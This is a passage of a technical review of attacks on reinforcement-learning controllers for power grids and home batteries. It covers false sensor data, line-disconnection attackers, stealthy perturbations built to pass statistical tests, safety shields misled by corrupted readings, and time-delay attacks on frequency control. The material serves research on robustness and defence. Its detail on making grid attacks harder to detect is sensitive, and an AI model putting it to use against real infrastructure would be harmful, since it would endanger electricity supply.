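Zeros and very large values have effects that small errors do not. A false loading of zero on the most heavily loaded line hides its overload, whatever the threshold. A very large value is far outside the range the neural network trained on. An input that normally lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 0.5 contributes at most 0.5 to the next layer. If the input is changed to 1,000, it contributes 500 and can outweigh the rest of the observation.

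Four combinations of timing and size are possible, and the published comparison covers the two at opposite corners:

| | Small changes only | Zeros and very large values allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | Random agent | Not tested |
| Learned moments | Not tested | RL-trained agent |

Comparison with the gradient-based agent doesn't establish whether timing or size explains the RL agent's blackouts, because the gradient-based agent optimises each step separately and isn't trained to save its changes for a critical hour. To test both explanations, a tester could retrain the RL agent under the random agent's limits and also let the random agent insert zeros and huge values. If the retrained agent still caused blackouts, timing would be the main reason. If random zeros did nearly as much damage, the main reason would be size.

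Some evidence suggests that learning alone can be enough for an attacker to do harm. Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary did serious harm to a simulated robot that had withstood a gradient-based attack with the same limit. The example with the two lines also needs no extreme value. However, the grid mostly survived when the random agent changed up to 33.7 actions per 1,000 steps, so it can absorb many wrong choices. An attacker restricted to small errors might have trouble causing the few wrong choices that the grid can't absorb.

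The distinction matters in practice because extreme values are the easiest to catch. Power flowing into a substation must equal power flowing out, so a false zero on a line in service breaks the balance, and a state estimator with enough redundant meters would reject it. A loading of 1,000 fails a range check. If such values caused most of the damage, a simple filter on the agent's inputs would prevent much of it. If timing caused most of it, the filter would do little, and the result would be more worrying than it looks. Until someone runs the two missing tests, the figure of less than 30% should be taken to apply only to an agent whose inputs are unchecked.

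### Disconnecting real lines

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning in Grid2Op. Their attacker disconnects power lines but does not alter the data, so the grid agent's observations are correct.

Pan and colleagues attacked agents that had placed well in the 2020 competitions. They allowed attacks on about one line in six, excluded lines whose loss causes an immediate blackout, and spaced attacks 50 steps, or a little over four hours, apart. Their larger grids are subsets of the standard 118-bus grid, with 36 substations and 59 lines. An episode lasts at most 864 steps, or three days. The table shows the average number of steps two winning agents survived over ten scenarios.

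| Attacker | First agent, 14-bus grid | First agent, 118-bus subset | Second agent, 118-bus subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random lines | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| RL-trained, white-box | 160 | 35 | 7 |

Randomly disconnecting lines cut the first agent's survival on the larger grid from 738 steps to 55, and the trained attacker reduced it only slightly further. With falsified data, by contrast, random changes did little and the trained attacker caused nearly all the harm. Disconnecting a line always shifts power onto neighbouring lines, whereas a random error in a reading often has no effect.

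It is unclear how much of this is the agents' fault. The attacks came 50 steps apart, so an agent that lasted 55 steps had lost one or two lines. Operators normally run a grid so that it survives the loss of any single line, a rule called N-1 security. Either the agent had put the grid in a state that broke this rule, or the test grid was already too weak to satisfy it. Pan and colleagues didn't test a do-nothing agent under the same attacks, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

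Their transfer tests suggest that the attack's success depends heavily on the grid. An attacker trained against the first agent also cut another competition agent's run from 451 to 98 steps and a simple baseline agent's from 128 to 27, without access to either. Pan and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned which lines are critical, rather than the quirks of one policy, and that keeping an agent's code secret is therefore not a sufficient defence. Both conclusions are reasonable for line attacks but don't carry over to falsified data, which can harm the grid only through the policy's actions.

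The attackers trained against weaker agents were less effective, because an attacker learns little from an opponent that fails anyway. The first agent lasted 444 steps against an attacker trained on the simple baseline, which fails early even without an attack. The same probably applies to perturbation agents. If a tester trains one against a poor policy, a good policy may then appear robust only because the attacker is weak.

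### What adversarial training recovered

Pan and colleagues then trained the first agent for 100 rounds without an attacker and another 100 rounds with one, and repeated this with three kinds of attacker. The table shows how many of 864 steps the agent survived on the 118-bus subset. The top row differs slightly from the earlier figures because the researchers scored these runs differently.

| Attacker in training | No attack | Random lines | Favouring loaded lines | RL-trained |
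|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random lines | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| RL-trained | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the RL-trained attacker raised survival under that attacker from 46 to 333 steps, or from about four hours to 28, but the grid still failed well before the end of the third day. Training against random disconnections helped only slightly against them and not at all against the trained attacker.

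The agent trained against the strongest attacker also did best without any attack, finishing all ten clean episodes. Chung and Zhang found a similar benefit in voltage control, but a longer or luckier training run could have explained it. That explanation is weaker here because agents trained against random attackers had the same number of rounds and improved much less.

The figure of 333 steps is probably optimistic, because the agent was tested against the same fixed attacker it had trained against. A new attacker trained against the hardened agent might find lines whose loss the agent had not learned to handle. Pan and colleagues left training the attacker and defender in alternation for later work, partly because earlier research had found that it converges slowly.

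Training against line losses could even be a drawback when the data is false. The hardened agent has learned to respond quickly when its observations indicate a lost line. If an attacker forges such an observation on a healthy grid, the agent may respond just as quickly, and its emergency action would then disturb the grid. Running the hardened agent against the three perturbation agents would show whether robustness to line losses and robustness to false data help or hinder each other.

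### The AI4REALNET evaluation

The work of Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos is part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. Its partners include RTE and the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT, according to *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation of the project's software. The software is meant mainly for assistants that make suggestions to operators, and the project planned to assemble its parts on a machine at RTE in April 2026.

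CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project's year to September 2025, describes an evaluation plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios across the three sectors. Perturbation agents for each sector simulate cyberattacks and failures, and the plan measures resilience by how the system recovers. Other indicators cover the people involved, including their workload and trust in the assistant. According to the project's *Evaluation and test protocols*, two validation campaigns are to produce the results.

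The official account describes the 62 indicators but gives no robustness figures, so the 14-bus test remains the project's main published evidence on corrupted observations. With that many indicators, almost any agent will score well on some, so readers can only judge the outcome if the project says beforehand which few decide whether an agent passes.

The project's 2026 competition on Grid2Op again tests line outages. The grid has 118 buses and 186 lines, and each scenario lasts a week. An opponent attacks 22 of the lines, divided into three regions, and disconnects each target for two hours on average. Attacks in a region are nominally 32 hours apart. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered a controller without a learned decision rule. It collects promising actions, simulates each two steps ahead and picks the best. It completed 189 of 208 scenarios in the final test.

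Part of the controller's success came from a loophole. The opponent cancels an attack if any line it may attack in that region is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line per region disconnected whenever the loading allows. In 764 local runs, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62, and completed scenarios rose from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose the trick and warn that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the weakened grid.

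Without the trick, the controller still completed 89% of the local scenarios, while a controller that does nothing completed 20%. A controller that simulates before it acts can evidently survive repeated line losses on this grid. The attacks in Pan and colleagues' test came more often and on a different grid, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that the collapse after 55 steps is not typical of automatic control.

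The same loophole could arise in tests with false data. If a perturbation agent follows a fixed rule, a grid agent that trains against it can learn the rule. For example, it might learn that a zero always means an attack and ignore zeros, which would improve its score without making it more robust to a reading that is 10% too low. Krame Kadurha and colleagues propose attackers with explicit aims, information and resources that adapt their timing and targets. Such attackers would be as useful in tests that corrupt observations as in tests that attack lines.

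Several agents may also split control of a large grid. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for this arrangement. It would allow a test in which only one agent receives false data and the others have to make up for its mistakes.

### Safety shields and the data they read

Another approach is to use a runtime safety shield, which checks each action before it takes effect because a policy will sometimes choose badly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a simple shield for Grid2Op. The shield simulates the next step using the action the policy proposes. If the simulation predicts that any line would exceed a loading of 0.98, the shield rejects the action and does nothing instead.

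Malik tested the shield on a 14-bus grid, starting each episode with a line outage and stopping it after 200 steps. In the hierarchical version in the table, a policy chooses among a few simple switching actions before the shield is applied.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest loading | Rejected actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
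| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the plain policy's survival but didn't keep the lines within their limits (the average peak was 1.14). It can't, because an outage may overload a line before the policy acts, and a shield that falls back on doing nothing leaves the overload in place. Malik therefore goes too far in describing safety as a guarantee that holds whatever the policy does.

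The hierarchical result may be weaker than it looks. The policy could only do nothing or disconnect a single line. On an ordinary 14-bus grid, an agent that does nothing lasts 847 steps on average, more than four times the length of these episodes, so Malik should have included a do-nothing agent in the comparison. On a larger grid, the learned policy survived all 200 steps even without a shield. The preprint still contains drafting notes about missing figures, which is another reason to treat its numbers with caution.

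None of these tests corrupted the data. The shield starts its simulation from the observed state, and whether it receives the same observation as the policy decides whether it can help against a false reading. Suppose again that two lines have limits of 100 MW, and that the shield rejects anything above a loading of 1:

- Line 1 carries 95 MW, but its reading is 75 MW. The policy proposes a switching action that moves 15 MW onto it. The shield predicts 90 MW and lets the action through, and the line ends up with 110 MW.
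- Line 2 is overloaded at 105 MW. Line 1 carries 80 MW, but its reading is 100 MW. The policy proposes to move 10 MW from line 2 to line 1, which would bring both below their limits. The shield predicts 110 MW on line 1 and rejects the action, and line 2 stays overloaded until it trips.

The false data led the shield to allow a harmful action and then block a helpful one. With correct data, it would have made the right decision both times. The shield introduced the second failure, since the policy alone would have relieved the line. An attacker who knows about the shield could target it instead of the policy, because its simple, public rule is easier to predict than the policy's reactions.

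Other checks have the same problem. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller starts its simulations from the observation, so its good record under outages depends on accurate readings. Dogoulis and Cordy train a neural network to predict the overload that each action would cause. On the 36-substation grid, their method takes about one millisecond per step, compared with 184 for simulating every action. The decision to intervene, the predicted risks and the policy all use the same observation, so one false reading can distort all three. AI4REALNET's software includes a function that predicts when an agent is about to fail, which would also need data that the attacker hasn't altered.

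*FLARE* (2026) tested language-model agents that restore supply on a local network from degraded observations. A guard rejected 15,706 proposed actions, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe, and no unsafe action reached the grid. This result would be impressive if the guard worked from the degraded observations, but unsurprising if it checked the simulator's true state.

A tighter limit helps if the errors are small, but no margin is enough if a loaded line reads zero. If every reading may be up to 5% too low, a shield that rejects predicted loadings above 0.95 keeps the true loading at or below 1, provided it predicts the effect of the action correctly. It also rejects some harmless actions when the readings are correct.

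Separate measurements offer better protection. The relay that trips an overloaded line measures the current on the spot, so false data at the control centre doesn't affect it. A shield could likewise read a second set of meters over a separate network. A state estimate based on the same meters as the policy's input would help the shield little, because matched errors pass through the estimator and would reach both the shield and the policy.

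In a simulator, the shield and the policy can end up with different data by accident. A tester may alter the numbers that go to the policy while the built-in simulation function still starts from the true state. The shield then has information that no real control room would have, and its test results will look excellent. A sound test would run the same shield once with true data, once with the policy's corrupted data and once with separate readings that have errors of their own. It would count both the harmful actions that get through and the helpful ones that the shield blocks.

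## Building energy controllers and alterations meant to go unnoticed

The attacker that blacked out the 14-bus grid could insert zeros and huge numbers, which a simple filter would catch. *The ART of CityLearn*, a master's thesis (Broda-Milian, 2024), tested a home battery controller to see how much harm an attacker can do with readings that still look ordinary. The main results also appear in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024).

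### Why home batteries matter to a grid

Both works use CityLearn, which simulates a district of buildings with equipment such as batteries, solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars. Every simulated hour, a controller receives data such as the weather, the electricity price and the battery's charge, and decides how much to charge or discharge the battery. The district's demand is the total its buildings draw from the grid, minus what they feed back. Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues (2024) warn in *CityLearn v2* that such equipment can create new demand peaks if it isn't coordinated well.

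If 200,000 home batteries start charging at 5 kW each at the same time, they add 1 GW of demand to the grid, about the output of a large power station. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) examines how attackers could use many such devices together to disrupt the grid's frequency. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite a simulation of the Polish grid in which an attacker controlling less than 5% of the load could set off cascading failures with a well-timed attack. The UK plans cyber security rules for companies that control large loads, such as car-charging firms. According to *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025), regulators need to know how much load it takes to cause unsafe frequency swings before they can decide which companies to cover.

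If many homes run the same policy on the same weather feed, an attacker might be able to make them all charge in the same hour with one false forecast, without compromising each home separately. CityLearn can't simulate the effect on the grid because it has no grid model, and it doesn't limit how much power a building can draw except during a simulated outage.

### Wrong actions and harmful actions

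Broda-Milian trained a policy for a single home, using weather and demand recorded in California. It received 31 inputs, of which 17 described the weather, and chose among 20 levels of charging and discharging. The main score was

Σ max(0, Eₕ) with the controller / Σ max(0, Eₕ) without a battery

where Eₕ is the home's net draw from the grid in hour h. On clean data the policy scored 0.88, meaning that the home drew 12% less electricity from the grid than it would have without a battery.

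An untargeted attack is meant to change the policy's action to any other action, while a targeted attack is meant to produce a particular one. To find the most harmful targets, Broda-Milian trained a second policy with the reward reversed, so that it learned to waste electricity, and then searched for the smallest change to the inputs that would make the home's policy choose the same action. The table shows the scores over a simulated year. Ramping is the sum of the hour-to-hour changes in net draw.

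| Data | Electricity | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Untargeted, within a set limit | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Untargeted, smallest change | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Targeted, smallest change | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The untargeted attacks changed about 99% of the policy's actions but did little harm. The new action was usually only two or three levels away from the original, and the attacks changed charging to discharging, or the reverse, in only 6–8% of hours.

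The targeted attack did far more damage but was easy to spot. It changed the most heavily altered input by 29% of that input's normal range in an average hour and by 80% in the worst hour. Temperature readings were off by several degrees.

Broda-Milian and colleagues describe the effect as more than tripling power consumption. This is misleading because the score counts the energy a home draws from the grid without subtracting the energy it feeds back. Suppose a home uses 1 kWh every hour, and its battery charges by 5 kWh in the first hour and discharges 5 kWh in the second. The home draws 6 kWh in the first hour and feeds back 4 kWh in the second. The score is 6 kWh, three times the 2 kWh the home would have drawn without a battery, although it has used no extra energy apart from battery losses. Much of the increase in the table must come from this way of counting, since a battery cannot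 use up that much energy itself. The electricity bill also roughly tripled, but the simulator's cost formula gives no credit for exports.

Total consumption is also the score they consider most important for the grid. Peak demand is a better guide, because a blackout depends on demand at one moment rather than on a yearly total.

### What the bifurcation layer changes

An attack that reverses the policy's decision does more harm than one that shifts it slightly, and it requires a smaller change to the inputs than forcing the worst possible action. The bifurcation method aims to cause any reversal.

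The network behind the policy gives every action i a score zᵢ, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. Let y be the action it would choose on clean data. An untargeted attack tries to make

z_y − max zᵢ, over all i other than y

as small as possible. Once this is negative, another action has won. The bifurcation method keeps the same formula but takes the maximum only over a group G. If the policy wants to charge, G contains all the discharging actions.

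Suppose the scores are 2.0 for light charging, 1.8 for heavy charging, 1.5 for light discharging and 0.9 for heavy discharging. An untargeted attack only has to close a gap of 0.2, but the battery then just charges a little faster. A targeted attack on heavy discharging has to close a gap of 1.1. The grouped attack has to close a gap of 0.5 and makes the battery discharge when it should charge. To build the grouped attack, Broda-Milian left the controller unchanged and added a final layer to the attacker's copy of the network. This layer outputs only the highest charging score and the highest discharging score.

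Continuous policies are harder to attack with standard tools. Most of these tools come from research on image recognition, where a network scores each label and an attack succeeds once a wrong label scores higher than the right one. A continuous policy outputs a single number, such as 0.2 for gentle charging, so there are no scores to compare. The bifurcation layer turns this output y into two scores, y and −y, which differ by 2y. An attack that reduces this difference pushes a positive y towards zero and then below it, so that the battery discharges. A direct attack, which only moves the output as far as possible, would change 0.2 to 1.0 rather than to −0.5 because 1.0 is farther away, and the battery would charge faster instead of discharging.

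The next table compares the two attacks when each can change an input by up to 5% of its range. The continuous policy was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) and the 20-level policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), both standard RL algorithms.

| Policy and attack | Electricity | Daily peak | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, direct | 1.02 | 1.11 | 27% |
| Continuous, bifurcated | 1.24 | 1.93 | 96% |
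| 20 levels, direct | 0.89 | 0.92 | 4% |
| 20 levels, bifurcated | 0.96 | 1.14 | 26% |

For the continuous policy, the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. As the paper describes the algorithm, the attack starts from the unaltered observation, where the direct attack's objective and gradient are both zero, so it has no direction to follow. It evidently did leave that starting point, since it reversed 27% of decisions, but a random starting point, like the one in Chung and Zhang's PGD attack, would have made a fairer baseline.

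### Why the size of a change does not settle whether it shows

Suppose the outdoor temperature rises by 1 °C an hour, and a monitor rejects any step of more than 1.5 °C. The three alterations in the table have the same average size.

| Alteration | Readings (°C) | Average change | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant offset | 20.5, 21.5, 22.5, 23.5, 24.5, 25.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
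| Alternating | 20.5, 20.5, 22.5, 22.5, 24.5, 24.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| One reading | 20, 21, 25, 23, 24, 25 | 0.5 | 4 |

The monitor detects the last two but misses the offset. It would miss even a 2 °C offset if it was already present when monitoring began, but it would detect an alternating error of only 0.3 °C, which produces steps of 1.6 °C. A second thermometer, by contrast, could reveal a large offset more easily than a small alternating error.

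Broda-Milian and colleagues weakened their attack on the continuous policy until the altered readings looked plausible. The final version could change most inputs by up to 3% of their range, for example by 0.9 °C if the temperature varied by 30 °C over the year. It did not change the time or solar output, barely changed net consumption, and kept every input within its normal range, so that sunlight, for example, never became negative. Keeping inputs within their normal range was enough on its own to reduce the damage by more than a third.

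To measure stealth, they used a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of data could come from the same source. Their test calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

The observations a and a′ are from the first set, and b and b′ are from the second. The function k is close to 1 for similar observations and close to 0 for very different ones. If the sets have the same distribution, the terms nearly cancel. Resampling the data 10,000 times shows how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the measured one.

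Clean data from consecutive months, weeks and days often failed this test because the weather and people's habits change. The researchers got a usable baseline only by randomly splitting each day's 24 hours into two groups of 12, which they did 100 times. The MMD between the original and altered data was lower than in any of these 100 clean comparisons.

This is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems. The altered data covers the same hours as the original, with each observation changed slightly, while the two halves of the clean data cover different hours, so the altered copy is likely to resemble the original more closely than the clean halves resemble each other. The researchers call the test a best case for the defender, who would not normally have the originals. But a defender who had them could find every change by subtracting one set from the other.

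The time-series analysis, which applied the same test to the size of the changes from one hour to the next, did separate the altered data from the clean data, with a reported probability of 0% that the two had the same distribution. The attack calculates its changes for each hour separately, so they tend to jump about like the alternating error in the table. Even so, 97.6% of the hourly changes were within the range found in clean data. A defender could probably tell from a long record that something was wrong but would struggle to identify the false hours, and an attacker who wants to cause a spike in demand may need only a few. An attacker could also limit the jumps between hours, though this would presumably reduce the damage.

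The attack was stealthy only by the tests its designers chose. A building's owner could also compare the outdoor temperature, humidity and sunlight readings with those from a second weather service, and check whether the battery's charge is consistent with its previous charge and the last command.

### Which controllers held up better

The table shows how much the 3% attack raised each policy's scores. The researchers added a continuous policy trained with PPO to separate the effect of continuous actions from that of the algorithm.

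| Policy | Electricity | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 levels, PPO | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| Continuous, PPO | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| Continuous, SAC | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

A rise of 0.085 cancels most of the saving from the SAC policy, which performed about as well as the 20-level policy on clean data. The 0.273 rise in its daily peak is more serious. If such homes made up a tenth of a grid's peak demand and their peaks coincided, the attack would raise the grid's peak demand by up to 2.7%.

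Broda-Milian and colleagues conclude that fixed levels make a policy more robust without reducing performance. This is plausible because small changes to the inputs shift a continuous output but often don't change which action scores highest, as may have happened with the transmission-grid agent. But the advantage does not extend to ramping, where SAC did best. The continuous PPO policy also needed 80 times as much training and a different reward, so it differed in more than its actions. The policy with 20 levels was also the one that the targeted attack manipulated so badly, so it is robust only to small changes.

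Adversarial training was less successful for Broda-Milian and colleagues than in Chung and Zhang's voltage study. They used Zhang and colleagues' method of training against a learned adversary. When the adversary could make large changes, the policy learned never to use the battery, so attacks could not affect it but it was useless. When the adversary was limited to smaller changes, the policy learned to rely more on the time of day, which the adversary could not alter, so its robustness depends on an accurate clock. This policy's performance fell less under every attack than the ordinary policy's did, but it used more electricity on clean data and still drew more from the grid under the untargeted attacks. Broda-Milian and colleagues advise against the method for a home but think it could make sense for a large storage plant.

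### How much depends on access to the policy

The attacks described so far are all white-box. The researchers also tried a black-box attack, in which the attacker records the policy's observations and actions, trains a substitute network to imitate it, and uses the substitute to calculate the input changes. Random noise of up to 20% of each input's range had no significant effect on electricity use, so the substitute helped. But the attacker had to change inputs by about 13% for the 20-level policy and 6% for SAC to cancel the policy's savings, and the researchers found that changes above 3% were statistically detectable. An attacker without a copy of the policy would therefore have to accept less damage or a higher risk of discovery.

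In CityLearn, Broda-Milian found that attacking only in the hours the policy rated most valuable did no more harm than attacking at random hours. On the transmission grid, by contrast, a few false readings during an overload could cause a blackout. A simulated home whose grid never fails has no such critical hour, so the result is weak evidence about real grids.

### Faulty sensors in buildings

More recent work on buildings deals mainly with faults. *CityLearn v3* (2026) can make a reading missing, noisy, biased, stuck or clipped while the physical load stays the same. It can also falsify forecasts and drop commands, and it marks missing readings so that a controller does not treat them as zero. The tester schedules these problems in advance, which suits simulating faults better than simulating an attacker who adapts. Researchers could use this version to check whether a policy that withstands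 the 3% attack also copes with a stuck meter.

Heating and cooling controllers usually need an independent source of information to handle a bad sensor. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) uses neural networks, trained with help from a physical model, to give the RL controller a credible temperature when a sensor fails. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a check that predicts a faulty sensor's reading from healthy ones and requires redundant sensors. This supports cross-checking as a defence, although an attacker who alters all the sensors together could defeat it, as with the residual test on a transmission grid.

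*From Data to Valves* (2026) presents a learned controller for cooling valves whose forecaster has a proven limit on the influence of any single corrupt reading. The paper validates the forecaster on 18 months of data recorded every five minutes. The limit helps when a sensor occasionally produces a wild value, but it protects much less against the attacks in CityLearn, which alter many readings slightly. The forecaster's memory covers three days, or 864 readings from each sensor, so hundreds of small errors in the same direction can still add up to a large one.

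## Delayed signals in frequency control

A delay makes readings reach the controller late but, unlike the attacks on home batteries, does not change their values. The 10 MW battery in the first section was too small to move the British grid's frequency, so late readings only made it respond late. Delay is a worse problem for a controller that does move the quantity it measures, because its late readings do not yet include the effect of its latest commands.

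Suppose the frequency of a small grid jumps to 0.1 Hz above its target. At every step, the controller removes exactly the deviation shown by the reading it has just received. The table gives the true deviation in tenths of a hertz.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step late | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
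| Two steps late | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

When readings arrive one step late, the controller corrects the deviation, then corrects it again because the next reading still shows it, and the frequency swings indefinitely. When they arrive two steps late, the swings grow. Every reading in the table is accurate for the time it was taken. If the controller corrected only half of the measured deviation at each step, the swings would die away even with the two-step delay.

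### The delay margin

The same loop in continuous time is

dx/dt = −k·x(t−τ)

where x is the deviation, τ the delay, and k the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts. To find the longest delay the loop tolerates, try a solution of the form x = e^(st). This gives

s = −k·e^(−sτ)

The deviation dies away if every solution s has a negative real part. Without a delay, s = −k and the loop is stable. As the delay grows, the loop becomes unstable when a solution reaches the imaginary axis, so that s = jη and the deviation swings at a constant size. Böttcher, Otto and colleagues (2019), in *Time delay effects in the control of synchronous electricity grids*, find stability limits for a model of the European grid in this way. Here it gives

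jη = −k·cos(ητ) + j·k·sin(ητ)

The real parts match only if cos(ητ) = 0, which first happens at ητ = π/2. The imaginary parts then give η = k. The loop is therefore stable as long as

kτ < π/2

The longest tolerable delay, π/(2k), is the delay margin. A controller with k = 0.5 per second halves a deviation in 1.4 seconds when there is no delay, and its delay margin is about 3.14 seconds. A more aggressive controller with k = 2 per second is four times as fast without a delay, taking 0.35 seconds, but its margin is only a quarter as long, about 0.79 seconds.

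At the limit, one full swing lasts four times the delay. The correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so it is still pushing the frequency down when the frequency falls past its target. Control gets worse well before this point. Once kτ exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, the frequency overshoots its target before settling. With k = 0.5, this happens once the delay exceeds about 0.74 seconds.

### Load frequency control

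Grid operators correct the frequency in layers. In primary control, each participating power station measures the frequency locally and adjusts its output within seconds. This stops the frequency from changing further but leaves it away from its target. Secondary control, also called load frequency control or automatic generation control, then brings it back. A control centre collects the frequency and the power flows to neighbouring areas, combines them into a single number, the area control error, and sends a signal to the power stations every few seconds. Secondary control is more exposed to delays because its measurements and commands travel over long-distance networks.

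Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Load Frequency Control of Nonlinear Power Systems*, write the standard model as three equations, here slightly rearranged:

2H·dΔf/dt = ΔP_m − ΔP_d − D·Δf
T_t·dΔP_m/dt = ΔP_g − ΔP_m
T_g·dΔP_g/dt = ΔP_c − Δf/R − ΔP_g

Δf is the frequency deviation, ΔP_m the change in the turbine's output, ΔP_d the change in demand, and ΔP_g the change in the position of the valve that feeds the turbine. H measures the inertia of the rotating machines, and D measures how far demand falls by itself when the frequency falls. The term Δf/R is primary control. ΔP_c is the secondary command, which may come from a learned policy. The turbine and the valve take time to respond (T_t and T_g), so a command acts slowly even if the network delivers it at once, and any network delay adds to that lag. The three equations leave out that real generators don't respond to very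 small commands and can change their output only at a limited rate.

In Böttcher and colleagues' model, the secondary command at time t depends on the area control error G as it was τ seconds earlier:

P(t) = −K_P·G(t−τ) − K_I·∫G

where the integral also stops at t − τ. They split continental Europe into two areas and set the gains to realistic values. After a brief disturbance, the simulated grid recovered with no delay, swung more and more with a delay of 2 seconds, and recovered again with a delay of 4.5 seconds.

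The grid recovers at a delay of 4.5 seconds because, in a steady oscillation, a correction that comes a whole cycle later arrives at the same point of the swing and has the same effect. The simple loop above stays unstable once the delay exceeds its margin, but a grid whose areas swing against each other can become stable again at longer delays. Raising K_I removed some of these stable regions, and above a certain delay no choice of K_P kept the grid stable. The European grid works with secondary control that updates every two to five seconds, so the model's exact values should not be taken literally. The pattern still matters for testing, because a test at 4.5 seconds alone would have missed the failure at 2 seconds.

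### Time-delay attacks

Sargolzaei, Yen and Abdelghani (2014), in *Delayed inputs attack on load frequency control in smart grid*, say they were the first to propose deliberately delaying frequency control signals, which they call a time-delay-switch attack. Shahkar and Khorasani (2020), in *A Resilient Control Against Time-Delay Switch and Denial of Service Cyber Attacks*, consider delays to both the measurements sent to the controller and the commands sent to the power stations. *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021) also allows the delay to vary over time.

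Encryption does not prevent delays, because an attacker can hold back a message without reading or changing it. However, delays are easier to detect than well-made false data if the sender timestamps each message and both ends have accurate clocks.

Lou, Tran and colleagues report the most detailed test of such an attack on secondary control in *Assessing and Mitigating Impact of Time Delay Attack*. Using a commercial grid simulator and a test grid with 37 buses in three areas, they delayed the area control error on its way to the power stations and tried 7,900 combinations of delay and total demand. The grid stayed stable with delays of up to 6 seconds at a demand of 600 MW, but only up to 2 seconds at 1,000 MW. How the demand was spread over the grid did not affect stability. They give the limit at 795 MW as 2 seconds in one passage of the paper and 3 in another, so the stability boundary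 is probably accurate only to about a second.

Lou and colleagues call a grid stable if its swings stay bounded, and safe if the frequency also stays within 0.5 Hz of its target and no line exceeds its capacity. The next table shows how long the grid took to leave the safe range after the attack began, with demand at 800 MW.

| Change in demand | No delay | 2 s delay | 3 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
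| 40 MW less | Safe | Safe | 276 s |
| None | Safe | Safe | 944 s |
| 40 MW more | 149 s | 149 s | 149 s |

With 40 MW of extra demand, the grid became unsafe at the same moment with or without a signal delay, so that failure is not evidence of the attack's effect. Without the no-delay column, it would have looked like one of the attack's fastest successes. A 3-second delay caused the damage in the other two rows, but slowly. When the frequency takes almost 16 minutes to become unsafe, operators have time to act if they know what is happening.

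Lou and colleagues base their remedy on the delay margin. When the power station measures a long delay, it lowers the gain until the grid is safe again, and the operator disconnects customers only if that is not enough. The lower gain slows correction for as long as the attack lasts. The remedy also relies on knowing the delay, which they assume is constant and measured with synchronised clocks.

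*Random delay attack and its applications on load frequency control* (Wu, Weng and colleagues, 2019) studies random delays instead of assuming a constant delay. In the simulation, randomly delaying the commands made the frequency diverge quickly, even when the controller tried to compensate, and the disturbance spread from the attacked area to its neighbours.

A late command can also do harm where there is no fast control loop to destabilise. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) considers commands that tell customers' equipment to change its power draw but take effect hours late, when the grid may need the opposite change. Delaying a command disturbs demand by a larger amount and for longer than blocking it, because the operator first goes without the change and then gets it at the wrong time. However, according to a calculation the paper cites, an attacker would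 have to control two to three and a half times the grid's primary reserve to shift the frequency by 1 Hz.

### Five ways for data to be late

A simulator can produce all the common kinds of delay with a buffer that holds readings between the sensor and the controller. The simulator stores each reading with its measurement time and a release time, and at every step the controller receives any readings whose release time has arrived. In the table, the frequency starts at 50.00 Hz and falls by 0.02 Hz a second, and the sensor sends one reading a second. The last four columns show the reading that the controller uses.

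| Condition | What the buffer does | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Releases at once | 49.94 | 49.92 | 49.90 | 49.88 |
| Constant delay | Waits 2 s | 49.98 | 49.96 | 49.94 | 49.92 |
| Jitter | Waits 1 or 2 s, keeps the order | 49.96 | 49.96 | 49.94 | 49.90 |
| Reordering | Waits 1 or 3 s, ignores the order | 49.96 | 49.98 | 49.92 | 49.94 |
| Loss with hold | Deletes the readings from 4 and 5 s | 49.94 | 49.94 | 49.94 | 49.88 |
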